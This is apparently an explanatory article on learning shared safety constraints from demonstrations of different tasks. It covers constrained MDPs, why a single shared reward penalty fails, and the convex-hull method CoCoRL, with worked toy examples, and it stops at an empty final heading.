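# Learning the safety constraint that demonstrations of different tasks have in common

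## What is observed, and what is to be recovered?

Inverse constraint learning is a branch of machine learning that uses recordings of experts behaving safely to infer the rules they were obeying. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function, a numerical statement of the goal, that would make the recorded behaviour the best available. In the multi-task version, the experts pursue different goals in the same setting, and the learner looks for the constraint they all respect. The learner must then pursue a new goal without breaking that constraint.

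*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes its main example from driving. Some drivers turn left at a crossroads and others turn right, and they prefer different speeds, but all of them keep their distance from other cars and stay on the road. Nobody has written down what any of them wanted. The hope is that a learner could extract the common rules from these recordings and then drive safely straight across the crossroads, even though none of the recorded drivers went straight.

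The other standard example is set in a kitchen, where you expect a friend making toast or cleaning the dishes not to break plates, even if you don't say so. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, want a household robot to learn this rule by watching people do various chores. They argue that such rules are hard to express mathematically and easy to leave out, because a human helper would take them for granted. Their method is given the chore shown in each recording and a way to score it. Lindner and colleagues assume no such information about the drivers, which accounts for much of the difference between the two methods.

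### Policies, rewards and costs

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step t the agent is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on that state and action. These transition probabilities are the *dynamics*. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A *reward* function r(s, a) attaches a number to every action in every state, and the *return* of a policy is the expected discounted total:

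G_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *task* is one reward function. All tasks share the same dynamics and safety rules.

A *cost* function c_j(s, a) has the same form as a reward function but measures something unwanted. Its expected discounted total under a policy π is J_j(π), and the *threshold* ξ_j is the largest total allowed. A policy is safe if J_j(π) ≤ ξ_j for every j. Solving a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) means finding the safe policy with the highest return.

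The driving simulation of Lindner and colleagues has four costs, for speeding, being too close to another car, being in a collision and being off the road. Each cost equals 1 at any step where its violation occurs, and the thresholds are 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1 respectively. They interpret the collision threshold as a limit of 5% of steps. A policy can therefore count as safe even if it sometimes crashes, provided the average stays low enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call such constraints soft. A hard constraint sets the threshold at the lowest possible cost, usually zero, in which case no run may incur any cost. The plate rule, as most people would mean it, is hard.

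### Why occupancy measures make the problem linear

Returns and costs look complicated as functions of a policy, but they become simple once the policy is described by where it spends its time. The *occupancy measure* μ_π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that π takes action a in state s. Every visit to the pair (s, a) earns the same r(s, a), so the visits can be grouped by pair:

G_r(π) = Σ μ_π(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all s and a

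J_j(π) = Σ μ_π(s, a) c_j(s, a), summed over all s and a

Both are weighted sums of the entries of μ_π with fixed weights, so they are linear in the occupancy measure. Each constraint J_j(π) ≤ ξ_j therefore requires the occupancy measure to lie on or to one side of a hyperplane.

They are not linear in the policy. Suppose an agent enters a corridor with probability p and, once inside, runs with probability q. The expected number of runs in the corridor is pq, so doubling both probabilities quadruples it. The policy's early choices affect how often the agent reaches later ones, and the occupancy measure already accounts for this.

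Not every table of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The total time in a state must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from everywhere else. With μ_0 for the starting probabilities and P for the transition probabilities, this reads

Σ_a μ(s, a) = μ_0(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) μ(s′, a′), with the last sum over all s′ and a′

These conditions are also linear, so if the rewards, costs and dynamics are known and the states are few enough to list, finding the best safe policy is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. Dividing μ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s then gives the policy.

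A car has too many possible positions and speeds to list, so a shorter summary has to replace the full table. *Features* are a chosen list of d measurements f(s, a), such as whether the car is speeding, and the *feature expectations* f(π) are their expected discounted totals under π. If every cost is a weighted sum of features, c_j(s, a) = φ_j · f(s, a), then J_j(π) = φ_j · f(π). Safety then depends on the policy only through the d numbers in f(π), which we can estimate by averaging over recorded runs.

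In a small finite world this loses nothing, since each state-action pair can have its own feature. In a large one, someone has to choose the list of features. If no feature represents pedestrians, two policies can have identical feature expectations even though only one of them stops at the crossing. The list can also be too long. Lindner and colleagues define nine driving features but use only the four about speeding, distance, collisions and leaving the road when they infer constraints. They report that all nine would work, but the learner would then need more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to find out that the other five are harmless.

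### The formal problem

There are k demonstrated policies π_1, …, π_k, all of them safe and each with its own reward function r_1, …, r_k. They share the same cost functions and thresholds, which are hidden from the learner. Given a new reward function r_eval, the learner has to find a policy that earns a high return on it while satisfying the same hidden constraints.

Let F be the *true safe set*, all policies with J_j(π) ≤ ξ_j for every j, and let S be the *inferred safe set*, the policies that a method treats as safe after seeing the demonstrations. If S lies inside F, whatever the learner picks from S is safe. The price of caution is the *regret* on the new task:

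regret = (highest return in F) − (highest return in S)

Staying safe and earning high reward on a new task are each easy alone but difficult together. A learner can stay safe by only repeating one demonstrated policy, but that policy may be useless on a new task. If the learner instead treats everything as permitted, it never misses any reward but may act unsafely.

Kim and colleagues use a slightly different setup, in which each recording comes with its reward function, runs have a fixed length with no discounting, and the learner looks for one cost function. The learner searches a *constraint class* C, a set of candidate constraint functions assumed to contain the true one.

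Kim and colleagues think that recovering the true cost function exactly is too ambitious a goal. They are right in general, because demonstrations cannot distinguish between two candidate constraints that differ only in states no expert ever visits. A learned constraint is enough for acting safely on a new task if it is correct wherever the new reward might lead the agent.

A further obstacle is that different constraints can produce the same best behaviour, and more data of the same kind cannot tell them apart. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) considers a car driving through a forest. The driver's rule is not to hit a tree, but a careful driver also never gets into a state, fast and close to a trunk, from which a crash is inevitable. Avoiding the trees and avoiding all the states that lead inevitably to them produce exactly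 the same best policies, so safe driving cannot reveal which rule the driver had in mind. Qadri and colleagues prove this for hard constraints, and show that an idealised single-task learner recovers the larger set of states. That set depends on the brakes, so one learned from a car with good brakes would be too small for a car with bad ones. Learning a constraint common to several tasks therefore relies on the assumption that they all share the same dynamics.

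### Why one task gives little evidence

If the rewards are known and an expert passed up something that would have earned more reward, it was probably forbidden. This inference easily goes wrong with a single task, because an expert also avoids whatever is useless for that task. If a driver only turns left, we can't tell from the recordings whether the road on the right is closed or just not needed.

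Kim and colleagues describe how a learner can infer a constraint that is too strict. Many reinforcement learning methods reward a policy for keeping some randomness, so the trained policy has a small probability of reaching every reachable state. The constraint that best separates this policy from the expert then forbids every state the expert skipped. It fits the demonstrations well but fails on a new task whose goal lies in one of those states.

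Demonstrations of two tasks can still be too few to recover the shared constraint exactly. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) simulates two kinds of walker on a grid of 36 tiles, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks, with water forbidden to both. From 20 recorded walks, the method correctly marked the water as off limits, but it also marked several safe tiles that neither walker had any reason to cross.

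Demonstrations with different goals help the learner in two ways. Experts with new goals visit places that earlier experts did not, which shows that those places are allowed. Some goals also offer more reward beyond what the rule permits, so the expert stops exactly at the boundary. A constraint is *binding* when the expert meets it exactly and would earn more reward without it. Only tasks with a binding constraint give positive evidence that anything is forbidden, and the learner needs some information about the reward to recognise them.

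### A three-action example

A small example makes these points exact. It has one state and one decision, with three actions a, b and c. A policy is the vector of their probabilities (p_a, p_b, p_c), which is also its occupancy measure. The hidden rule is p_a ≤ 0.5, meaning that a policy may choose a at most half the time. Written as a CMDP, the problem has a cost of 1 for a and 0 for b and c, with a threshold of 0.5. Lindner and colleagues use one-state problems like this in their proofs and as a test bed.

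Three experts, each with a different reward function, choose the best policy that the rule allows.

| Reward for (a, b, c) | Best policy without the rule | Best safe policy | Its return | Does the rule bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.75 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.75 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | No |

All possible policies form a triangle whose corners are "always a", "always b" and "always c". The rule cuts off the first corner, leaving a true safe set with four corners: (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The experts demonstrate the first three. The fourth, "always c", is also safe, but no expert had a reason to demonstrate it.

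Suppose first that the learner knows the rewards. The first expert wanted more of a but held back, so some rule forbids it. That rule could be "a at most half the time" or "b at least half the time", perhaps along with "never c". The second expert never plays b and plays c half the time, which rules out both "b at least half the time" and "never c". The third always plays b, so there is no upper limit on b and no obligation to play a. An additional rule that c may be played at most half the time is still consistent with all three demonstrations, and a fourth expert with reward (0, 0, 1) would show whether it exists.

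If the rewards are unknown, the first expert might have liked a and b equally and chosen between them at random, and the second might have liked a and c equally. All three demonstrations would then be optimal even with no rule. Lindner and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the reward is zero everywhere and any behaviour is optimal. Without some assumption about the rewards, then, demonstrations can show that a policy is permitted but not that one is forbidden.

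### What each method needs to know

Liu and colleagues observe that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, and that most methods resolve this ambiguity by assuming the rewards are known. Approaches to the multi-task problem differ mainly in what they assume instead or in addition.

CoCoRL, the convex hull method of Lindner and colleagues, treats only weighted averages of the demonstrated policies as safe. MT-ICL, the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues, alternates between training a policy for each task and choosing the constraint that penalises those policies most relative to the experts. Neither method needs equations for the dynamics, but both need an environment in which to train policies, usually a simulator.

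In an older line of work from robotics, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) posed the problem of a constraint shared across tasks and solved it on a grid of safe and unsafe cells. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaced the grid with a formula for the unsafe region, such as a box with unknown edges. The motivating example is a robot arm that must not spill a cup of coffee, wherever the cup starts and wherever it has to go. Both methods require exact knowledge of the cost that the demonstrator minimises, which is the negative of the reward used here. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) allows the cost to have some unknown parameters. In one of its examples, however, the permitted range of parameters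 included demonstrators who wanted the longest path instead of the shortest, and the method could not certify anything as safe or unsafe.

Shah and colleagues use joint inference to sort unlabelled recordings into groups and to estimate a reward for each group along with the common constraint.

The main limitation of the robotics work has been its need for known dynamics, and recent work relaxes this requirement. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn a local model of the dynamics from the safe demonstrations and represent the constraint with a neural network. Their main setting still assumes a known reward.

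| Approach | Rewards of the demonstrated tasks | Dynamics | Features | Form of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull: Lindner and colleagues | Not needed | No model needed | Needed | Costs linear in the features |
| Multi-task game: Kim and colleagues | Needed | No model needed | Not needed | A class C that contains the true constraint |
| Parametric methods: Chou and colleagues | Needed, in 2020 only up to parameters | Needed, though in 2019 a simulator is enough | A known map from behaviour to the quantities constrained | A grid in 2018; later a formula, given or built up from simple shapes |
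| Joint inference: Shah and colleagues | Not needed, but assumed linear in the features | Needed | Needed | A set of forbidden states |

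## Why not learn one shared penalty from all the tasks?

The simplest way to pool the demonstrations is to treat the safety rule as part of every expert's reward. Each expert then maximises the sum of a task reward and a penalty for unsafe behaviour that is the same across tasks. IRL can infer this sum. The learner would only have to split each inferred reward into its two parts and add the shared part to the reward for the next task, without thresholds or constrained optimisation.

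*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) sets up the problem this way. In one of its examples, a car has a task reward for parallel parking, which it could earn in full while boxing in the vehicles next to it. The unchanging part of the reward represents courtesy and the other principles of good driving. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to robot arms. In its experiments, a shared reward learned from one task was useless for training a new agent from scratch, even on the same task. Learning the shared reward from many different tasks solved the problem.

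Both papers assume that the experts maximise such a sum, and Glazer and colleagues trained their simulated experts on one. There is therefore a shared penalty for the learner to find. If the experts are obeying a constraint instead, there may be no such penalty.

### Splitting the inferred rewards

Lindner and colleagues built three versions of the penalty approach to compare with their own method. The first infers a separate reward for each demonstration and takes the average as the shared part. This works only if the task-specific parts of the rewards cancel out. If most drivers like going fast, the average will include a reward for speed, which the learner then carries into the next task.

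The second version simultaneously infers a task part for each expert and a part shared by all of them. The split is ambiguous because adding any function to the shared part and subtracting it from every task part leaves all the sums unchanged, so the demonstrations fit equally well. In the implementation based on maximum entropy IRL, the learner trains a policy on its current guess and compares the policy's feature expectations with the expert's. It then uses the same difference to correct both parts, so the result depends partly on each part's learning rate.

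The third version removes this ambiguity by giving the learner the true task rewards, so the learner has to infer only the shared penalty. This version can still fail, even though it is the fairest test of the idea.

### Why a penalty cannot single out a mixture

Every ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, one that never randomises. In a finite problem, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The return is linear in the occupancy measure, so it is highest at some corner.

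A constraint cuts through this solid and creates new corners, where the policies may randomise. In the three-action example, the limit of one half on a created the corners (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). A penalty leaves the solid unchanged and affects only which of the original corners is best. If the expert randomises, a penalty can at most make several of those corners tie.

Lindner and colleagues use this to prove that IRL can be unsafe (Proposition 1). Their example has one state, one decision and two actions, x and y. One cost limits the probability of x to at most 1/2, and another does the same for y. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the only safe policy is to choose each action with probability 1/2. An IRL algorithm that learns from an expert following this policy must infer equal rewards for x and y, because otherwise the policy would not be optimal. But with equal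 rewards, always choosing x is also optimal, and that is unsafe.

The proposition shows only that some of the optimal policies are unsafe. The coin toss is also optimal, and a maximum entropy learner would toss the coin and stay safe because it spreads its choices evenly over equally good actions.

The same issue arises when the costs are known. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call it the scalarization fallacy. Even with exactly the right weight, subtracting the weighted cost from the reward and solving the resulting unconstrained problem does not usually solve the constrained one. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example in which the best constrained policy randomises with probability 2/3, while the fixed-weight problem has a deterministic solution.

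### Two tasks that no shared penalty can explain

Proposition 2 of Lindner and colleagues covers several tasks, and it holds even with careful tie-breaking. The setting is the same, and tossing a fair coin is again the only safe policy. The first task gives a reward of 1 for either action. The second gives 0 for x and 1 for y. The experts for both tasks therefore toss the coin.

Let w(x) and w(y) be the shared penalties for the two actions. For the coin toss to be optimal in both tasks, x and y must tie in each of them once the penalty is subtracted:

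First task: 1 − w(x) = 1 − w(y), so w(y) = w(x)

Second task: 0 − w(x) = 1 − w(y), so w(y) = w(x) + 1

They cannot both be true. The calculation already uses the true rewards and the experts' exact policies, so more recordings or a better IRL algorithm would not resolve the contradiction.

The three-action example has many safe policies, so the learner still has something to decide. This avoids the possible objection that an example with only one safe policy is contrived.

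### The same fault in the three-action example

A shared penalty explains all three demonstrations in the earlier table, so those examples do not reveal the problem. The rule binds for the two experts with rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5), and for both of them a is worth 0.5 more than the next-best action. A penalty of 0.5 on a therefore makes the top two actions tie in both tasks. The third expert, with reward (0, 1, 0), still chooses b.

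In a new task with reward (1, 0.2, 0), the best safe policy is again to choose a and b half the time each, for a return of 0.6. But a's reward is now 0.8 higher than b's, so the penalty on a must be 0.8 to make them tie. The table shows what an agent does in the first task and in the new one as the penalty on a increases.

| Penalty on a | Reward (1, 0.5, 0), best safe return 0.75 | Reward (1, 0.2, 0), best safe return 0.6 |
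|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a and b tie | Always a, which breaks the rule |
| 0.65 | Always b, return 0.5 | Always a, which breaks the rule |
| 0.8 | Always b, return 0.5 | a and b tie |
| 1 | Always b, return 0.5 | Always b, return 0.2 |

No penalty in the table gives the right behaviour in both tasks. Adding penalties on b and c doesn't help, because the penalty on a would have to exceed the penalty on b by 0.5 for one task and by 0.8 for the other.

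Even when a and b tie, the right policy is only one of many equally good ones, because choosing a always, never or half the time gives the same penalised return. The limit of one half isn't in the penalty, so it has to come from somewhere else.

Adding randomness to the agent's choices does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(penalised reward / 0.1), as a maximum entropy learner might. With a penalty of 0.5, it chooses action a just under half the time in the first task, which is nearly perfect, but in the new task it does so about 95% of the time.

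A penalty of 1 is safe in both tasks, but the agent gives up a third of the available return in the first and two thirds in the second. So in this example, a large enough shared penalty is safe, but no shared penalty is both safe and efficient. In the coin-toss problem, even a large penalty doesn't help, because always choosing x and always choosing y are both unsafe.

### The right multiplier depends on the task

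The weight that produces the tie is the constraint's *multiplier*. When the constraint's cost is multiplied by this weight and subtracted from the reward, the best constrained policy is also optimal for the penalised reward.

It equals the extra return that the agent could earn per unit if the limit were relaxed slightly. Suppose that the rule allowed a a share ξ of the time instead of one half. The best safe returns would be

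0.5 + 0.5ξ for reward (1, 0.5, 0)

0.2 + 0.8ξ for reward (1, 0.2, 0)

The slopes, 0.5 and 0.8, are the multipliers. For the task with reward (0, 1, 0), the best return is 1 whatever the limit, so the multiplier is 0. All these tasks have the same constraint, but the gain from breaking it varies with the reward. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) uses the same relation between slope and multiplier for a different kind of limit, a budget for acquiring measurements.

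The multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. An expert with reward (10, 5, 0) behaves exactly like one with reward (1, 0.5, 0), but the matching penalty is 5 instead of 0.5. A penalty learned from rewards on one scale will be too small or too large for a task whose rewards use another.

How much this matters depends on the type of constraint. If the constraint is hard, one large penalty can work for every task in a finite problem, as long as the rewards are bounded. The limit is already the lowest possible cost, so no policy can go below it, and a large penalty doesn't distort the choice among safe policies. With a soft constraint, a large penalty also rewards the agent for cutting its cost far below the limit, which is why the agent in the table gives up a altogether. Moskovitz and colleagues note a similar exception to the scalarization fallacy when a threshold is close to the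 highest or lowest possible value.

Demonstrations do not show how large the penalty for a hard constraint needs to be. Liu and colleagues give an example with two routes, where the shorter passes through a forbidden state. Suppose the shorter route is worth 10 and the longer 9, and the expert takes the longer. Any penalty above 1 explains this choice, so a learner might settle on 1.5. If a new task lowers the value of the longer route to 8, the shorter one is worth 8.5 after the penalty, and the agent goes through the forbidden state. A learner that had marked the state as forbidden would still take the longer route. Lindner and colleagues suspect that a penalty of the wrong size also explains why their IRL baselines broke more constraints on new driving tasks.

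### When a penalty is the better model

Some shared rules are better expressed as penalties than as constraints. Glazer and colleagues point out that a hard constraint cannot express mild discouragement, such as a rule to use electricity when the task needs it but not waste it. A soft constraint does not express this well either, because it gives the agent no reason to use less once it is under the limit.

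Demonstrations can help to distinguish a limit from a penalty when the tasks differ in how much experts could gain by incurring more cost. Experts who obey a limit stop at the same cost however much more they could gain. In the example, both experts therefore choose a 50% of the time. Experts who face a penalty incur more cost once the gain outweighs the penalty. At a penalty of 0.65, the expert with reward (1, 0.5, 0) would never choose a, and the one with reward (1, 0.2, 0) would always choose it. This comparison requires more than one task and at least some knowledge of the rewards.

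### Rescaling the constraint for each task

Kim and colleagues' method, MT-ICL, learns one cost function for all tasks but gives each task its own multiplier, so the agent in task i maximises that task's reward minus λ_i times the cost. They therefore argue, in reply to Lindner and colleagues, that Proposition 2 does not apply to their method. They are right in the three-action example, where a cost of 1 on action a, with a multiplier of 0.5 in one task and 0.8 in the other, produces both of the ties that a single penalty could not.

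The learner takes only the cost function and a limit to a new task, where it finds a new multiplier by constrained reinforcement learning. The multiplier starts at zero. In each round, the learner trains a policy on the penalised reward, then raises the multiplier if the policy's cost is over the limit or lowers it if the cost is under. These updates bring in the limit, which the penalty alone leaves out. With reward (1, 0.2, 0), the agent chooses *a* while the multiplier is below 0.8 and *b* once it passes 0.8. The multiplier keeps crossing that value, so over many rounds the average policy comes close to half *a* and half *b*, which is the best safe policy.

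Only the average is reliable, so Kim and colleagues' algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from all the rounds. Using the latest policy alone can go wrong. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit, it alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground within a single run.

A learner could also try to extract a constraint from rewards that IRL has already inferred. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits the inferred reward into a task part and a remainder, but uses the remainder as a constraint on new tasks rather than a penalty. Liu and colleagues doubt that such a conversion is easier than learning the constraint directly. Recovering the cost function from the inferred reward requires the multiplier, and finding the multiplier amounts to solving the constrained problem.

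Kim and colleagues' reply is also limited, because the coin-toss problem has two opposing constraints, one on x and one on y. For the two tasks in the proof, a single cost that limits y to half the time is enough, with a multiplier of 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. But suppose a third task gives a reward of 1 for x and 0 for y. Its expert also tosses the coin, and explaining that requires a limit on x. A multiplier cannot be negative, so no rescaling turns a limit on y into a limit on x. This case lies outside Kim and colleagues' assumption that there is one true cost function. Covering it would require a second cost function, with its own multiplier for each task.

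## How can a safe set be built without knowing any reward?

CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning) avoids the trouble with penalties and multipliers because it does not infer anything about the experts' goals. Lindner and colleagues use only the fact that the demonstrated policies are safe. If two policies are safe, then any policy whose feature expectations lie between theirs is also safe. The learner can search all such policies for the one that does best on its new task.

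A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The *convex hull* of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them. For points on a flat board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In CoCoRL the points are the feature expectations of the k demonstrated policies, and their hull consists of all the weighted averages

α_1 f(π_1) + α_2 f(π_2) + … + α_k f(π_k), where no α_i is negative and they add up to 1

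The inferred safe set S contains every policy π whose feature expectations f(π) equal one of these averages. This assumes that the learner knows f(π_1), …, f(π_k) exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from a limited number of recorded runs, which weakens the guarantee.

### Why every policy in the hull is safe

The proof takes one line. Suppose π is in S, and take any of the true constraints, φ_j · f(π) ≤ ξ_j. The learner knows neither the weights φ_j nor the threshold ξ_j, but each demonstrated policy meets the constraint, so

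φ_j · f(π) = α_1 φ_j · f(π_1) + … + α_k φ_j · f(π_k) ≤ α_1 ξ_j + … + α_k ξ_j = ξ_j

The same argument works for every j, so π satisfies all the constraints. Lindner and colleagues split this into two results, that the true safe set F is convex (Lemma 1) and that it therefore contains S (Theorem 1).

The argument doesn't require the learner to know how many constraints there are, or the demonstrators to be good at their tasks. A safe driver who often gets lost is as useful as an expert, and possibly more useful, because getting lost may produce unusual feature expectations. But a single unsafe demonstrator can invalidate the guarantee, because the hull would then include that demonstrator's policy too.

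The proof doesn't depend on the dynamics either. If the learner's car has worse brakes than the demonstrators' cars, the same policy will produce different feature expectations, but any policy whose feature expectations fall in the original hull still meets the constraints, as long as the costs are the same functions of the features and the thresholds haven't changed. Some parts of the hull may be unreachable with the new car.

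In the coin-toss problem, where every shared penalty failed, all the experts choose each action half the time. The hull is therefore a single point, and the learner must also choose each action half the time, whatever its new reward is.

### Averaging behaviour is not averaging action probabilities

Averaging the demonstrators' action probabilities state by state is the wrong way to build a policy in the hull, because the result can be unsafe even when every demonstrator is safe. Suppose a rule forbids running in the corridor from the first section. One demonstrator always enters the corridor and never runs there. Another never enters, but would run if it were inside. Both are safe. A policy that averages their action probabilities enters half the time and, once inside, runs half the time, so it breaks the rule in a quarter of episodes.

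*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves with a small CMDP that the set of safe policy parameters need not be convex. The corresponding sets of occupancy measures and feature expectations are convex, which is why CoCoRL works with those.

One correct way to average is to choose a demonstrator at random before the first step and imitate that demonstrator for the whole run. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, call this a mixed policy. Its expected totals are exactly the weighted averages of the demonstrators' expected totals. In the corridor example, the agent either enters and walks or stays out, so it never runs inside.

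The agent doesn't need to remember which demonstrator it chose. A weighted average of occupancy measures satisfies the flow conditions from the first section, because those conditions are linear. As *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* notes, the conditions are also sufficient, so some policy that depends only on the current state has exactly this average as its occupancy measure. In each state, that policy averages the demonstrators' action probabilities, weighting each demonstrator by α_i times the time it spends there. Only the first demonstrator spends any time in the corridor, so the second one's habit of running gets no weight there.

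### Turning the hull into costs and thresholds

The hull of finitely many points is a solid with flat faces, called *facets*. Each facet lies in a hyperplane that has the whole hull on one side, so a point x belongs to the hull exactly when it satisfies a finite list of inequalities

a_m · x ≤ b_m, one for each facet m

Each inequality has the same form as a safety constraint. If the learner defines a cost c_m(s, a) = a_m · f(s, a) with threshold b_m for each inequality, then a policy is in S exactly when it meets all of these constraints (Theorem 2). Lindner and colleagues call the resulting ordinary CMDP the inferred CMDP. The learner adds the reward for its new task and passes the problem to any constrained reinforcement learning algorithm.

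The three-action example is small enough to do by hand. The experts' policies are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), and with full occupancy measures as features, a weighted average of them has

p_a = 0.5α_1 + 0.5α_2

p_b = 0.5α_1 + α_3

p_c = 0.5α_2

Solving for the weights gives α_1 = 2(p_a − p_c), α_2 = 2p_c and α_3 = 1 − 2p_a. A policy is in the hull when none of these is negative, which means

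p_a ≤ 0.5, p_c ≤ p_a and p_c ≥ 0

The first condition is the hidden rule, which the learner has recovered exactly. The second, which requires the agent to choose c no more often than a, is spurious. It arises because the only expert who chose c chose a just as often. As a cost function, it assigns a cost of 1 to c and −1 to a, with a threshold of 0. The last condition is true of every policy.

The spurious rule matters only for some new tasks:

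| New reward for (a, b, c) | Best safe return | Best return in the hull | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| (0, 0.8, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the task in the first row, which exposed the shared penalty, the hull gives the best safe policy. In the last row, "always c" is safe and would earn 1, but the learner can earn only 0.5. It may choose c no more often than a, so it spends half its time on a, which earns nothing and is the only action the true rule restricts.

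The hull does guarantee a minimum level of performance. Every demonstrated policy is in S, so for any new reward, the best policy in S earns at least as much as the best demonstrated policy.

### Computing the facets

Lindner and colleagues find the facets with Quickhull, a standard algorithm for convex hulls. It starts with a solid whose corners are d + 1 of the points, where d is the number of features. It then picks a facet with points beyond it, finds the farthest of these points, removes the facets visible from that point, and joins the point to the rim of the hole with new facets. It repeats this step until no points remain outside and it has every facet of the hull. *Qhull* (2013) is a widely available implementation that works, in principle, in any number of dimensions and can also compute approximate hulls.

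The number of facets is the main practical limit. Fifty points can produce at most 50 facets with two features, 1,175 with four, and 177,375 with eight. These are worst cases, but every facet becomes a separate constraint that the reinforcement learning algorithm must handle. According to Gentoo Linux's package description, Qhull does not support medium-sized inputs in nine or more dimensions. That is a good reason to infer the driving constraints from four features instead of all nine.

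To keep the number of facets down, Lindner and colleagues add demonstrations greedily. The learner starts with one demonstration and repeatedly adds the one farthest from the current hull. It computes the distance from a point to the hull by solving a small quadratic program over the weights α_i. It can stop when all remaining demonstrations are inside the hull or very close to it. Every intermediate hull is part of the full one, so stopping early may reduce reward but never safety.

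Quickhull also needs the points to span all d dimensions, and often they don't. For example, two demonstrations span only a line, however many features there are. In such cases, Lindner and colleagues project the points onto the smaller space they span and compute the hull there. The inferred CMDP then also needs equality constraints that keep the policy in that space.

Some of these equalities are harmless. Action probabilities always add up to 1, so the points in the three-action example already lie in a plane, and one coordinate can be dropped without losing information. Other equalities can exclude safe behavior. If only the first two experts had provided demonstrations, the hull would be the line segment between (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the learner would have to choose action a exactly half the time, even though choosing it less often is safe.

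Exact requirements like this also cause problems for the solver. Ding and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges if some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, which is known as the Slater condition. Their upper bound on the multiplier is the reward at stake divided by that margin. A flat hull has no margin in the missing directions, so the guarantee no longer applies. In practice the solver has to accept small deviations from the equalities, which the safety proof does not cover.

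A learner can also avoid listing the facets. Miryoosefi and colleagues give an algorithm for finding a policy whose expected totals lie in any given convex set, and it needs only a way to compute the point of the set nearest to a given point. In each round, the algorithm picks a direction in feature space that points away from the set, then trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for moving the totals the opposite way. The distance between the set and the mixture of the policies from all T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from errors in training and estimation. To maximise a reward as well, the learner can require a minimum return and raise it until the problem becomes infeasible. For CoCoRL's hull, finding the nearest point is the same quadratic program as in the greedy method, so its difficulty depends on the number of demonstrations, not the number of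 facets. However, the mixture may still be slightly outside the hull when the algorithm stops.

### Why no larger set is certain to be safe

In the three-action example, the hull leaves out two thirds of the true safe set. Lindner and colleagues prove in Corollary 1 that no method using the same information could do better. For any policy outside the hull, there are constraints and rewards under which all the demonstrations are optimal but that policy is unsafe.

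This is because a policy π outside the hull violates at least one of the facet inequalities, so a_m · f(π) > b_m, while every demonstration satisfies it. If this inequality happens to be the true safety constraint, all the demonstrations are safe and π is not. The proof of the corollary stops there, so it shows only that the experts' behaviour is allowed, not that it is optimal. Assuming that their rewards are zero everywhere is enough to make it optimal as well.

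The conclusion also holds for experts who want something, as real experts do. Suppose all the facets are true constraints, so that the hull is exactly the true safe set. Every demonstration at a corner of the hull is then the single best policy for some reward, because for any corner of a solid with flat faces, some linear function reaches its maximum only there. In the three-action example, the rule that c may be chosen no more often than a could be a true constraint, and each of the three experts would still be doing the best thing possible for the reward in the original table.

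The learner can safely go beyond the hull only with more information about the constraints. In the driving simulation, for instance, the four costs count violations, so fewer of any kind can never be worse. CoCoRL doesn't use this fact. If every recorded driver speeds at least 2% of the time, it rejects a policy that never speeds, because that policy falls outside the hull. If the weights φ_j were known to be nonnegative, the learner could safely accept any policy for which some point in the hull has an equal or higher total on every feature.

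### Which policies are certain to be unsafe

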